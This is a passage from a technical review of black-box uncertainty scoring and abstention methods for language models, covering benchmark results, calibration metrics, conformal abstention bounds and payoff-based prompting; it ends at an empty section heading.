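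Wang and Zhang tested 24 black-box methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, which are open-ended, and from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They used 500 questions from each set and kept another 50 for tuning. The models reasoned before answering. Methods that needed samples used five, drawn at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.1 graded the open-ended answers.

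The table shows averages over the 12 combinations of model and open-ended question set. The last two columns measure calibration, and lower values are better.

| Method | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated percentage | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.245 |
| Stated full distribution | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
| One stated percentage, averaged over samples | 0.808 | 0.121 | 0.144 |
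| Stated full distribution, averaged over samples | 0.825 | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 | 0.167 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 | 0.160 |
| Degree measure | 0.782 | 0.135 | 0.157 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.781 | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| Average embedding similarity | 0.765 | 0.208 | 0.210 |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.173 | 0.172 |
| DiNCo, text only | 0.817 | 0.127 | 0.145 |
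| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 | 0.153 |

No method performed best in every test. SteerConf, which varies how much caution its prompts encourage, ranked answers best on HotpotQA and for both Qwen models. DiNCo did best on CoQA. For GPT-5-mini, asking for several candidate answers with percentages and averaging over samples gave the highest AUROC. The paper reviews SeSE but does not test it, so the benchmark provides no evidence on whether it outperforms semantic entropy.

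Averaging stated confidence over samples was the most reliable improvement. It raised the mean AUROC from 0.698 to 0.790 even for hedging words, the weakest form of stated confidence.

Whether sampling beat a single statement of confidence depended on the model. With GPT-5-mini, one request for a full distribution had a mean AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.769 for the best of the 11 sampling methods. With Qwen3-4B, the single request scored 0.765 and SelfCheckGPT, a sampling method, scored 0.801. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini may word the same answer in more varied ways, which would make measures of similarity less reliable. An operator therefore can't assume that the best method for a small open model will also be best for a commercial one.

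They also conclude that entailment is a better basis for comparing samples than embeddings. Two answers that name different dates or mutations can have very similar embeddings and still contradict each other. Four entailment-based methods had AUROCs of about 0.78, while the two embedding-based ones scored 0.765 and 0.771. But discrete semantic entropy, which also uses entailment, scored only 0.761, possibly because five samples can form only seven combinations of cluster sizes. Many questions therefore get the same score, and graded measures can still separate some of them.

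More elaborate designs did not always help. Collab has five agents answer using different skills, then has five more deliberate over the answers. Its AUROC was 0.787, about the same as the best sampling methods. Wang and Zhang think that agents with a minority answer may switch to a wrong majority answer. A method that compares the samples' reasoning step by step had an AUROC of only 0.698, probably because two sound arguments for the same answer can have different steps.

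The methods didn't all score the same answers. The sampling methods scored one set of low-temperature answers, 69.6% of which were right. Averaged stated confidence scored the answer with the highest average confidence, which was right 70.5% of the time in the full-distribution version. Some of the differences in AUROC may therefore come from differences in the answers scored. The number of requests also varied, so the table doesn't show which method works best with a fixed number of requests.

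### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The formulas for expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score are

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|, \qquad \text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i-h_i)^2$$

Here *b* is a band of answers with similar confidence, containing *n*_b of the *n* answers, and acc(*b*) and conf(*b*) are its accuracy and average confidence. *C*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *h*ᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if wrong. The next table applies both formulas to the ten-question example from the start, with one band for the five most confident answers and another for the five least confident. In the last row every answer has the same confidence, so all ten share one band.

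| Confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the uncertainty score | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.185 |
| 1 minus half the uncertainty score | 0.79 | 0.175 | 0.221 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

Six of the ten answers are right, so a constant confidence of 0.6 has a perfect ECE, though it can't help decide which answers to withhold. The Brier score penalises it because it never separates right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on the bands. With ten bands instead of two, the ECE in the top row rises from 0.05 to 0.35, because each band then contains a single answer.

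Neither formula makes sense for a raw sampling score. With five samples, semantic entropy ranges from 0 to 1.61 nats and the eigenvalue measure from 1 to 5, while semantic nearest neighbour entropy is usually negative. The simplest remedy is to put the score on a scale from 0 to 1. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, convert discrete semantic entropy *H* from *N* answers to

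$$C = 1-\frac{H}{\ln N}$$

For clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the conversion gives a score of 0.61. The score lies between 0 and 1, like a probability, but answers with this score are not necessarily correct 61% of the time. Matching scores to accuracy requires labelled answers, from which a program can learn how often answers with each score are correct. Wang and Zhang used their 50 reserved questions for this kind of tuning. The ECE of a sampling method therefore depends partly on the conversion, and they treat it as secondary evidence.

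Stated confidence needs no conversion, so its calibration is easier to interpret. Qwen3-4B answered only about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its single stated percentages had an ECE of 0.643. Asking for a full distribution and averaging over samples reduced this to 0.079. But averaging can make good calibration worse. GPT-5-mini answered 95.6% of CoQA questions correctly, and its single percentages had an ECE of 0.010, which rose to 0.108 after averaging. Wang and Zhang attribute the rise to a few inconsistent samples that lowered the confidence of answers that were nearly all correct.

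### Multiple-choice questions

When the possible answers are known in advance, a method can examine each of them. T3 (Think twice before trusting) has the model write an argument for every option, then shows it all the arguments and asks for probabilities. UF Calibration multiplies two quantities. The first is lower when the model's sampled answers disagree, and the second measures how firmly the model sticks to an option after that option's text is replaced with "all other options are wrong".

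These two methods had the highest mean AUROCs on TruthfulQA, 0.858 and 0.856. Asking for several candidate answers and averaging over samples scored 0.848, but semantic entropy scored only 0.692. A model may repeat a misconception in every sample, so arguments for the other options may reveal uncertainty that repeated sampling misses.

T3 can also make answers worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 66% of the questions with T3 and on 78% when it answered normally. A better ranking does not make up for many more wrong answers, so an operator should compare the final error rates as well as the AUROCs.

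### What text-only access costs

The benchmark covers only black-box methods, so it can't show whether token probabilities would have done better. Bouchard and Chauhan tested both black-box and white-box methods with uqlm, a Python toolkit they released. They took 1,000 questions from each of six sets, asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to answer them, and drew 15 extra answers per question for the black-box methods. The white-box methods scored the original answer by either the geometric mean of its token probabilities or the lowest one. Bouchard and Chauhan also had LLMs judge the answers and built an ensemble, a weighted average of all the scores with weights learned from graded answers.

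The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the system accepts. The first three columns of results show the score of the best method of each kind on each set.

| Questions | Text only | Token probabilities | LLM judge | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Google searches (NQ-Open) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
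| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| School science (AI2-ARC) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Obscure subjects (PopQA) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| School mathematics (SVAMP) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The best text-only method did at least as well as the best method using token probabilities on every dataset. However, the researchers tried six text-only methods and only two that used token probabilities, so the text-only group had more chances to produce a high score. The text-only methods also required 15 extra answers per question, while the token probabilities came with the original answer.

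The LLM judges scored low, but they were Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5, and Bouchard and Chauhan acknowledge that newer models might do better. In Wang and Zhang's benchmark, newer models' ratings of their own answers were much more useful than older models' ratings.

Some interfaces offer a middle course and return the probabilities of a few likely tokens at each step. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, use the 15 most probable. They call this black-box access, although the method needs more than text. Their basic score is the average entropy per token:

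$$EPR=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{15}p_{k,j}\log_2 p_{k,j}$$

where *L* is the number of tokens and *p*_{k,j} is the probability of the *k*th most likely token at step *j*. If a model is torn 73% to 27% between "C" and "D" in naming a KRAS mutant, that step has an entropy of 0.84 bits. In an eight-token answer with no other doubt, the average is only 0.11. The learned version therefore also uses the largest contributions anywhere in the answer. It takes its weights from answers to trivia questions that another LLM has marked right or wrong.

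The next table shows AUROCs averaged over four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters.

| Test | SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | Average token entropy | Learned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| WebQuestions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Missing financial documents | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

On the two general question sets, average token entropy from a single answer was only slightly better than using ten samples. The learned version did better, but it was trained on labelled answers, which SelfCheckGPT did not have. Moslonka and colleagues also used a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares word embeddings, not the NLI or LLM versions that its creators found most accurate. The largest gap was on the financial test, which used 50 questions about one company report and measured whether the model had received the relevant pages, not whether its answer was false.

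Working from text alone hurts some methods more than others. Semantic entropy loses little without token probabilities, but DiNCo ranked GPT-4.1's answers much less accurately without them. The gap was even wider for consistent errors, which a classifier on hidden states detected far better than semantic entropy did.

### Learning how to combine the similarities

A user with labelled answers can also train a text-only method. Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBA UQ*, draw samples at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5 and measure how similar each answer is to the others. Simply averaging the similarities gives the confidence version of the degree measure. Their two new methods learn how the pattern of similarities relates to correctness. One feeds the similarities to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The other uses Bayes' rule:

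$$P(\text{right}\mid s)=\frac{p_0\prod_k \alpha_k}{p_0\prod_k \alpha_k+(1-p_0)\prod_k \beta_k}$$

Here *p*₀ is the share of training answers that are right. For each other sample *k*, α*ₖ* is the probability of the observed similarity if the answer is right, and β*ₖ* is the probability of that similarity if the answer is wrong.

Suppose 60% of answers are right, and another sample matches a right answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. If three of five samples match, the formula gives a confidence of 0.57. If all five match, it gives 0.98.

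The second figure assumes that the five matches are independent evidence, which is false when the model makes consistent errors. A 40% match rate for wrong answers could also arise if every sample repeated 30% of them and samples matched the rest only one time in seven. In that case, the true chance of being right when all five samples match would be about 0.62. A random forest does not assume independence, so it could learn from the labels that full agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

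Bhattacharjya and colleagues tested their methods on nine datasets, three each for question answering, summarising and turning questions into database queries. They report that their methods were better calibrated than the ones they compared them with. They expect the trained versions to work best when the sampling procedure is the same in use as in training. Changing the model or temperature settings is therefore a reason to collect new labels.

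The uqlm ensemble also learns from graded answers, but the benefit was modest. Its F1 score was higher than that of the best text-only method on one of the six sets, equal on two and lower on three. Its advantage is that an operator doesn't need to know beforehand which method suits the questions.

### Faults in the tests

All these figures depend on a grader, and its mistakes can favour some methods. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets. They found that changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods.

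Answer length was one cause. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "It is the capital city, Paris". The answer's ROUGE-L F1, a common measure of word overlap, is 0.29. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the grader marks a correct answer wrong. A white-box method that multiplies token probabilities also gives longer answers higher uncertainty. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 and a six-token answer 0.53. The method then appears to have detected an error, when the overlap score and the probability are both low only because the answer is long.

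With word-overlap or embedding-based grading, answer length alone was competitive as an uncertainty score, but it came last when LLMs did the grading. Santilli and colleagues had people label 450 answers and found that LLM graders agreed with them best. This is a reason to doubt the word-overlap grading that Nguyen and colleagues used to test semantic nearest neighbour entropy. The same doubt applies to part of the SIMBA experiment, which used shared words to measure both similarity and correctness for questions and summaries. The experiment's database queries are a better test because the researchers ran each query and checked the result.

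If the same LLM grades the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score, one error can affect both. The SeSE experiments may have this problem, since GPT-5-mini graded the answers and perhaps also judged entailment. Wang and Zhang avoided it by using a separate NLI model, although their grader and one of the tested models both came from OpenAI.

Even random grading errors matter when a model is usually right. Moslonka and colleagues compared their LLM grader with people on 1,333 answers and found 95.7% agreement. Suppose a grader makes random errors on 4% of answers and the model is right 95% of the time. Of every 1,000 answers, the grader would mark 86 as wrong, but 38 of those would be right. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then be measured as about 0.67. Random errors move every method's measured AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method, which makes it harder to tell a good method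 from a poor one.

Strong models also make few errors, so their AUROC scores are imprecise. When GPT-5-mini stated full distributions on CoQA, it got about 28 of the 500 questions wrong. With so few errors, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05. Averaging over samples lowered that AUROC from 0.80 to 0.73, which could be due to chance. The 0.001 difference between SteerConf and averaged full distributions is also too small to justify choosing one over the other, as are the tiny gaps among the four leading entailment-based methods.

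Most of the questions are also short and factual, with a single reference answer. Wang and Zhang acknowledge that such datasets were not designed to test uncertainty, and they call for tests with longer conversations, tools and agents. An agent that misreads a file early may base every later step on the mistake, and a score for its final answer may not show where the error began.

### The cost of repeated answers

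Drawing ten samples takes ten extra generations if the system generates the displayed answer separately. Testing every pair for entailment in both directions adds 90 checks, though clustering needs only 18 if all the answers agree. The table compares this with designs that need less computation.

| Design | Extra generations | Entailment checks |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs among ten samples | 10 | 90 |
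| Clustering ten samples by meaning | 10 | 18 to 90 |
| Displayed answer compared with ten samples | 10 | 20 |
| All pairs among five samples | 5 | 20 |
| Exact answers from five samples | 5 | 0 |
| Stated full distribution | 0 | 0 |
| Exposed token probabilities | 0 | 0 |

A small NLI model can run the checks cheaply, but a commercial LLM running them one at a time would need 90 requests, nine times as many as the ten samples. At the Claude Fable 5.2 price used earlier, a service that answers 10,000 questions a day with 1,000 output tokens each would pay $400 a day for the answers and another $4,000 for ten samples of each. Taking five samples would halve the extra cost. Stating a distribution would add about $20 a day if it takes 50 more tokens per answer.

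The system can request all the samples at once, so users may wait only for the slowest sample and the comparisons. Bouchard and Chauhan still advise against NLI-based methods where responses must be fast. Moslonka and colleagues report that computing a score from token probabilities takes about 80 microseconds, while SelfCheckGPT takes at least 10 seconds.

Drawing fewer samples saves money but provides less information. In Wang and Zhang's tests with Qwen3-4B, the AUROC of sampling methods generally rose with more samples, while that of stated confidence did not rise steadily. An operator who averages stated confidence may therefore get most of the benefit from a few samples.

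If any disagreement is enough to flag a question, the system can draw samples one at a time and stop at the first conflict. For a question whose answers split 60% to 40%, this takes about three samples on average. The saving is smaller when most questions produce consistent answers, because the system must draw all ten samples before accepting an answer.

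## Turning a score into a decision to abstain

An uncertainty score only ranks questions, so the operator has to choose a cut-off before the system can abstain. The best cut-off depends on facts the score does not contain, such as how serious a wrong answer would be and how often the model gives one.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow proposed that a classifier should decline to classify an item when it is uncertain. The rule that bears his name compares two costs. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs *C*_wrong and an abstention costs *C*_abstain. If the chance of error is *p*, answering has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_wrong, so the system should answer only if

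$$p < \frac{C_{\text{abstain}}}{C_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an abstention, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%.

The rule requires a probability of error, and most uncertainty scores are not probabilities. An operator with labelled questions can skip the conversion, add up the penalties at each possible cut-off, and choose the cut-off with the lowest total. In the ten-question example from the start, if an abstention has a penalty of 1 and a wrong answer a penalty of 3, the best policy is to answer the six questions that score 0.5 or less, for a total of 7 (one wrong answer and four abstentions). If the penalty for a wrong answer rises to 5, the best policy is to answer only the first two questions, for a total of 8. The higher penalty reduces coverage from 60% to 20%.

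For a general-purpose assistant, the harm from a wrong answer is hard to estimate because it depends on how the answer is used. A wrong date may not matter in a quiz, but it may make someone miss a legal deadline. Many operators therefore set an acceptable error rate instead and look for the cut-off that achieves it.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among answered questions at every level of coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the trade-off between error rate and coverage for classifiers in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017. The area under the curve is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In the ten-question example it is 0.22, which is 1 minus the AURAC of 0.78.

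*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) was an early application to LLMs. It ranked Llama 2 models' answers to trivia questions by semantic entropy. Withholding the most uncertain 5% of answers raised the chat-trained model's accuracy from 84.4% to 86.0%, and withholding 25% raised it to 92.6%. These figures imply that about 60% of the answers withheld at the 25% setting were correct.

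Most of the signals that Tomani and colleagues tested are white-box. Their version of semantic entropy, the entropy over wordings and the likelihood of a single answer all need token probabilities. Their one text-only signal was a count of hedging words such as "perhaps". It was almost useless for finding wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.53, but it detected about half of the unanswerable questions.

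A single performance figure can mislead when a system can abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Of all questions, the first answers about 5% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most certain about. A fair comparison requires both models to have the same coverage, the share of questions they answer.

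### The same cut-off when errors are common and when they are rare

Suppose a cut-off withholds 70% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. The table shows the results on 1,000 questions for a model that would get 200 wrong and for one that would get 20 wrong.

| | 200 wrong answers | 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers withheld | 140 | 14 |
| Right answers withheld | 160 | 196 |
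| Questions left unanswered | 300 | 210 |
| Wrong answers given | 60 | 6 |
| Error rate without abstention | 20% | 2% |
| Error rate among answered questions | 8.6% | 0.8% |

With 200 wrong answers, the cut-off more than halves the error rate, but 160 of the 300 answers the system withholds are right. With 20 wrong answers, the system withholds 210 answers to prevent 14 errors. The score separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both cases, so the AUROC would be the same.

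Whether the cut-off is worthwhile depends on Chow's costs. In the first case, 300 abstentions prevent 140 wrong answers, so the cut-off is better than answering everything if a wrong answer costs more than 2.1 times as much as an abstention (300/140). In the second case, 210 abstentions prevent 14 wrong answers, so a wrong answer would have to cost more than 15 times as much. GPT-5-mini's error rate on CoQA is 4.4%, which is closer to the error rate in the second case. So as a model improves, using the same score to abstain becomes harder to justify unless errors are very costly.

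The errors that remain are also a biased selection. They will include the model's consistent errors, which no cut-off on disagreement can catch.

### Conformal abstention

An operator who wants an error rate of at most 5% could simply choose the least strict cut-off that achieves 5% on a set of labelled questions. But that cut-off may owe something to luck, and the error rate in use may be higher. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, add a small safety margin that makes the limit provable. One text-only version works as follows:

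1. Collect *n* typical questions with known answers. These are the calibration questions.
2. For each question, generate one answer at a temperature of 0 and ten more at 0.9.
3. Have the LLM judge which of the ten match the first answer. The number of matches is the confidence.
4. For each possible minimum number of matches, λ, count the calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly, *w*(λ).
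5. To keep the error rate within a limit α, use the lowest λ that satisfies

$$\frac{w(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 499 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, *w* + 1 can be at most 25, so the system may answer at most 24 of them wrongly. Adding 1 counts the next question as a wrong answer. With fewer than 19 calibration questions, even a cut-off that lets through no errors fails the test.

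The margin comes from conformal risk control, a framework that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024. The framework applies to any loss that never rises as the rule becomes stricter. Conformal factuality, which removes individual claims from long answers, uses a related calibration.

The number of matches can take only 11 values. If a minimum of six matches lets through 30 errors and a minimum of seven lets through 12, the operator has to choose seven and lose some coverage. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe a finer score, the expected number of matches, but computing it requires token probabilities. They tested their methods with Google's Gemini Pro and report that conformal abstention reliably kept errors within the limit. On a dataset with many long answers, scores based on matching led to far fewer abstentions than scores based on the answer's probability. On trivia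 questions, the two kinds of score did about equally well.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. A particular set may by chance produce a cut-off that is too lenient. The paper gives a second formula for how far the error rate might then exceed the limit. With 499 questions and a limit of 5%, this formula shows only that the rate will be below about 10.3% for at least 95% of calibration sets. The formula is conservative, so the true figure may well be lower.

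The guarantee also depends on how accurately the grader marks the calibration answers. On the long-answer dataset, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had an LLM compare each answer with the reference, then checked 100 comparisons by hand and found four mistakes. They allow for this by adding up to 5 percentage points to the measured error rate, so a measured 5% could be a true 10%.

### Errors among all questions and errors among answers

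Conformal abstention limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system leaves unanswered. Suppose the system answers 480 of the 499 calibration questions and gets 24 wrong. The error rate is 4.8% of all questions and 5% of the answers. If the system answers only 120 questions and gets 24 wrong, the error rate is still 4.8% of all questions, but 20% of the answers users receive are wrong.

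A model that is wrong 2% of the time already meets a 5% error limit, so the procedure would let it answer every question.

Most users care about the error rate among the answers they receive, but a limit on that rate is harder to guarantee. Making the system stricter can raise the share of answers that are wrong, as in the ten-question example, even though it never raises the number of wrong answers. This violates the condition that conformal risk control relies on. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that it also undermines Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method, which searches for a cut-off by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. The search can miss a cut-off that meets the limit because the risk does not always fall as the system becomes stricter.

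Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use confidence intervals to meet the harder limit. For each candidate cut-off, they count the calibration questions that the system would answer and the errors among them, and use these counts to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. They then choose the cut-off that lets the system answer the most questions while keeping this bound within the limit.

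They compare two bounds. The simpler one, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is

$$B = \frac{w}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where *m* is the number of answered questions, *w* is the number of wrong answers and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The other is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of errors. In the earlier example, the system answered 700 questions and got 60 wrong, an error rate of 8.6%. With δ at 5%, the Hoeffding bound is 13.2% and the exact bound is about 10.5%. An operator could therefore promise a limit of 11%, but not 9%.

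The choice of bound matters most for strict limits. If the system makes no errors on the calibration questions it answers, the Hoeffding bound needs 600 answered questions to support a 5% limit, and the exact bound needs 59. These figures apply to a single cut-off that the operator chose in advance. Trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the proof divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the exact bound needs 149 error-free answers.

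### How often a 5% limit is attainable

Dong and Shinnou tested their method on seven open models, scoring answers by semantic entropy with ten samples per question. They randomly split each dataset into calibration and test questions 100 times. The table shows results on trivia questions using the exact bound. A calibration failed if no cut-off met the limit, and coverage is averaged over the calibrations that succeeded.

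| Model | Error rate without abstention | Coverage, 5% limit | Failed calibrations out of 100, 5% limit | Coverage, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39% | 4 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62% | 0 | 100% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 67% | 0 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 0 | 94% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 30% | 99 | 57% |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 57% | 0 | 89% |

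Halving the error limit from 10% to 5% made the models abstain much more often. Even Qwen2.5 14B, which started with an error rate of 8.8%, had to leave more than a third of the questions unanswered. Llama 3.1 8B made more errors than Qwen2.5 14B but could answer more questions within the 5% limit, so accuracy alone did not determine how many questions a model could answer. With the Hoeffding bound, six of the seven models had no cut-off that met the 5% limit in any of the 100 splits, and Llama 3.1 8B had one in only 48.

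A failed calibration is useful because it shows the operator that the model and score can't support the promise. But an operator should be suspicious of a cut-off found after many failed calibrations. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the method either finds no cut-off or finds one that meets the limit. A method that rarely finds a cut-off can satisfy this guarantee even if the few it finds exceed the limit. Vicuna 7B found a cut-off in only one of 100 splits, and its error rate on the test questions was then 5.7%. On a set of common-sense questions, Vicuna 13B found one in 14 splits, with an average error rate of 5.5%.

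The experiments also depart from the proof by using the full δ for every cut-off instead of dividing it among them. Dong and Shinnou justify this by testing the cut-offs in a fixed order, on the grounds that risk changes almost steadily from one to the next. Fixed-order testing normally has to stop at the first cut-off that fails, but the printed algorithm continues and keeps the last one that passes. The method worked well in practice, with average error rates below the limit in nearly all cases, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

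Grading is another weakness. An answer to a trivia question counted as correct if its embedding was similar enough to the reference answer's, but Wang and Zhang observed that answers naming different dates can have very similar embeddings. The abstention procedure therefore limits only the errors that the grader detects, and the true error rate could be higher.

### When the questions change

Both kinds of guarantee assume that the calibration questions and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that swapping a new question with any calibration question would not change the probabilities. The model, the prompt and the sampling settings must also stay the same. If these conditions fail, the formula still produces a cut-off, but the promised limit is no longer guaranteed.

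Suppose the operator chose the cut-off in the earlier example using questions that the model gets wrong 20% of the time, and users then ask harder questions that it gets wrong half the time. If the cut-off still withholds 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the system answers 550 of every 1,000 questions and gets 150 of them wrong. The error rate among its answers rises from 8.6% to 27%. The operator would at least see coverage fall from 70% to 55%.

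A change in the type of error can be harder to notice. Suppose the model is still wrong 20% of the time, but more of its errors are consistent, so the cut-off withholds only 30% of all wrong answers. The system now answers 780 questions and gets 140 wrong, an error rate of 18%. It looks more useful because coverage has risen, and only new labelled questions would reveal that its answers have become less reliable.

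Users can also break the assumption without meaning to. If someone keeps resubmitting a question whose answer was withheld, random variation in the samples will eventually let some uncertain answers past the cut-off. Storing the first decision for each question would prevent this when the wording is identical, but not when the question is paraphrased.

Both Abbasi-Yadkori et al. and Dong and Shinnou drew their calibration and test questions from the same datasets, so their results don't show how much protection remains when the kind of question changes. An operator who expects several kinds of question could calibrate separately for each, but would need enough labelled examples of every kind.

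### Tests that reward guessing

A cut-off is necessary partly because models seldom abstain on their own. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three separate attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates. The instruction did not stop it from guessing, but comparing its answers would have revealed that it was.

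They attribute such guessing partly to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 right. The first scores 70 and the second 76, although the second has given 24 false answers. A developer who selects models by score will choose the second.

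Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has a probability *q* of being right, answering has a positive expected score when

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to *q* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With a target of 75%, the first model still scores 70, while the second falls to 4.

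This is Chow's rule expressed in points. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − *t*). The ratio of the first loss to the second is 1 − *t*, so the model should answer only if its chance of error is below 1 − *t*.

Kalai and colleagues want to add these penalties to mainstream tests instead of creating more specialised hallucination tests. They argue that developers will continue to reward guessing as long as the best-known rankings do. Stating the target also makes the scoring fair, because how often a model should abstain depends on the size of the penalty, and the model has no access to that number if it is hidden.

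Some tests use questions that have no answer, so abstaining is correct whatever the model's ability. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, is one example, and according to its subtitle, reasoning models fail on such questions. When a question does have an answer, whether a model should abstain depends on how likely that particular model is to be right.

### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

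A user can state rewards and penalties in a closed model's prompt without retraining the model. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a request for a confidence level and a list of five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. The model is told about these points but never receives a score.

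When the model abstained, the researchers required it to give its best guess, which shows how many of the withheld answers would have been right. The table gives results on PopQA's questions about obscure subjects. Each cell shows coverage, followed by the error rate among answered questions.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 97%, 53.3% | 100%, 44.4% | 96%, 68.3% |
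| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29%, 22.0% | 70%, 32.5% | 0.2%, 12.1% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56%, 32.3% | 71%, 33.0% | 45%, 57.1% |
| I-CALM | 56%, 35.5% | 71%, 32.2% | 45%, 51.5% |

Allowing the model to say "I don't know" had unpredictable effects, and Llama 3 8B answered almost nothing. I-CALM avoided this extreme. At the same coverage, however, applying an external cut-off to the model's stated confidence worked better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini and almost as well for Gemini. I-CALM was clearly better only for the small Llama model.

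Zong and colleagues summarise the comparison as a 28.7% improvement in abstention quality. They measure quality as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, which would be 0.5 in the example of 1,000 questions. The 28.7% is the average of an 8% fall for GPT-5 mini, a 16% rise for Gemini and a 78% rise for Llama, so it mostly reflects the result for Llama, the weakest model.

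The models also did not follow the stated rewards. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70%. GPT-5 mini was right on only 64.5% of the questions it answered. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have restricted the model to answers it was at least 99.4% sure of, but its error rate barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer still earned 1, the best policy was never to answer. The published rates imply that GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions.

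An announced payoff therefore influences how often a model abstains but does not control it precisely. An operator who needs a particular error rate still has to measure it on labelled questions. Zong and colleagues also suggest applying a cut-off to the stated confidence afterwards, using the same kind of exact bound as Dong and Shinnou.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence in training

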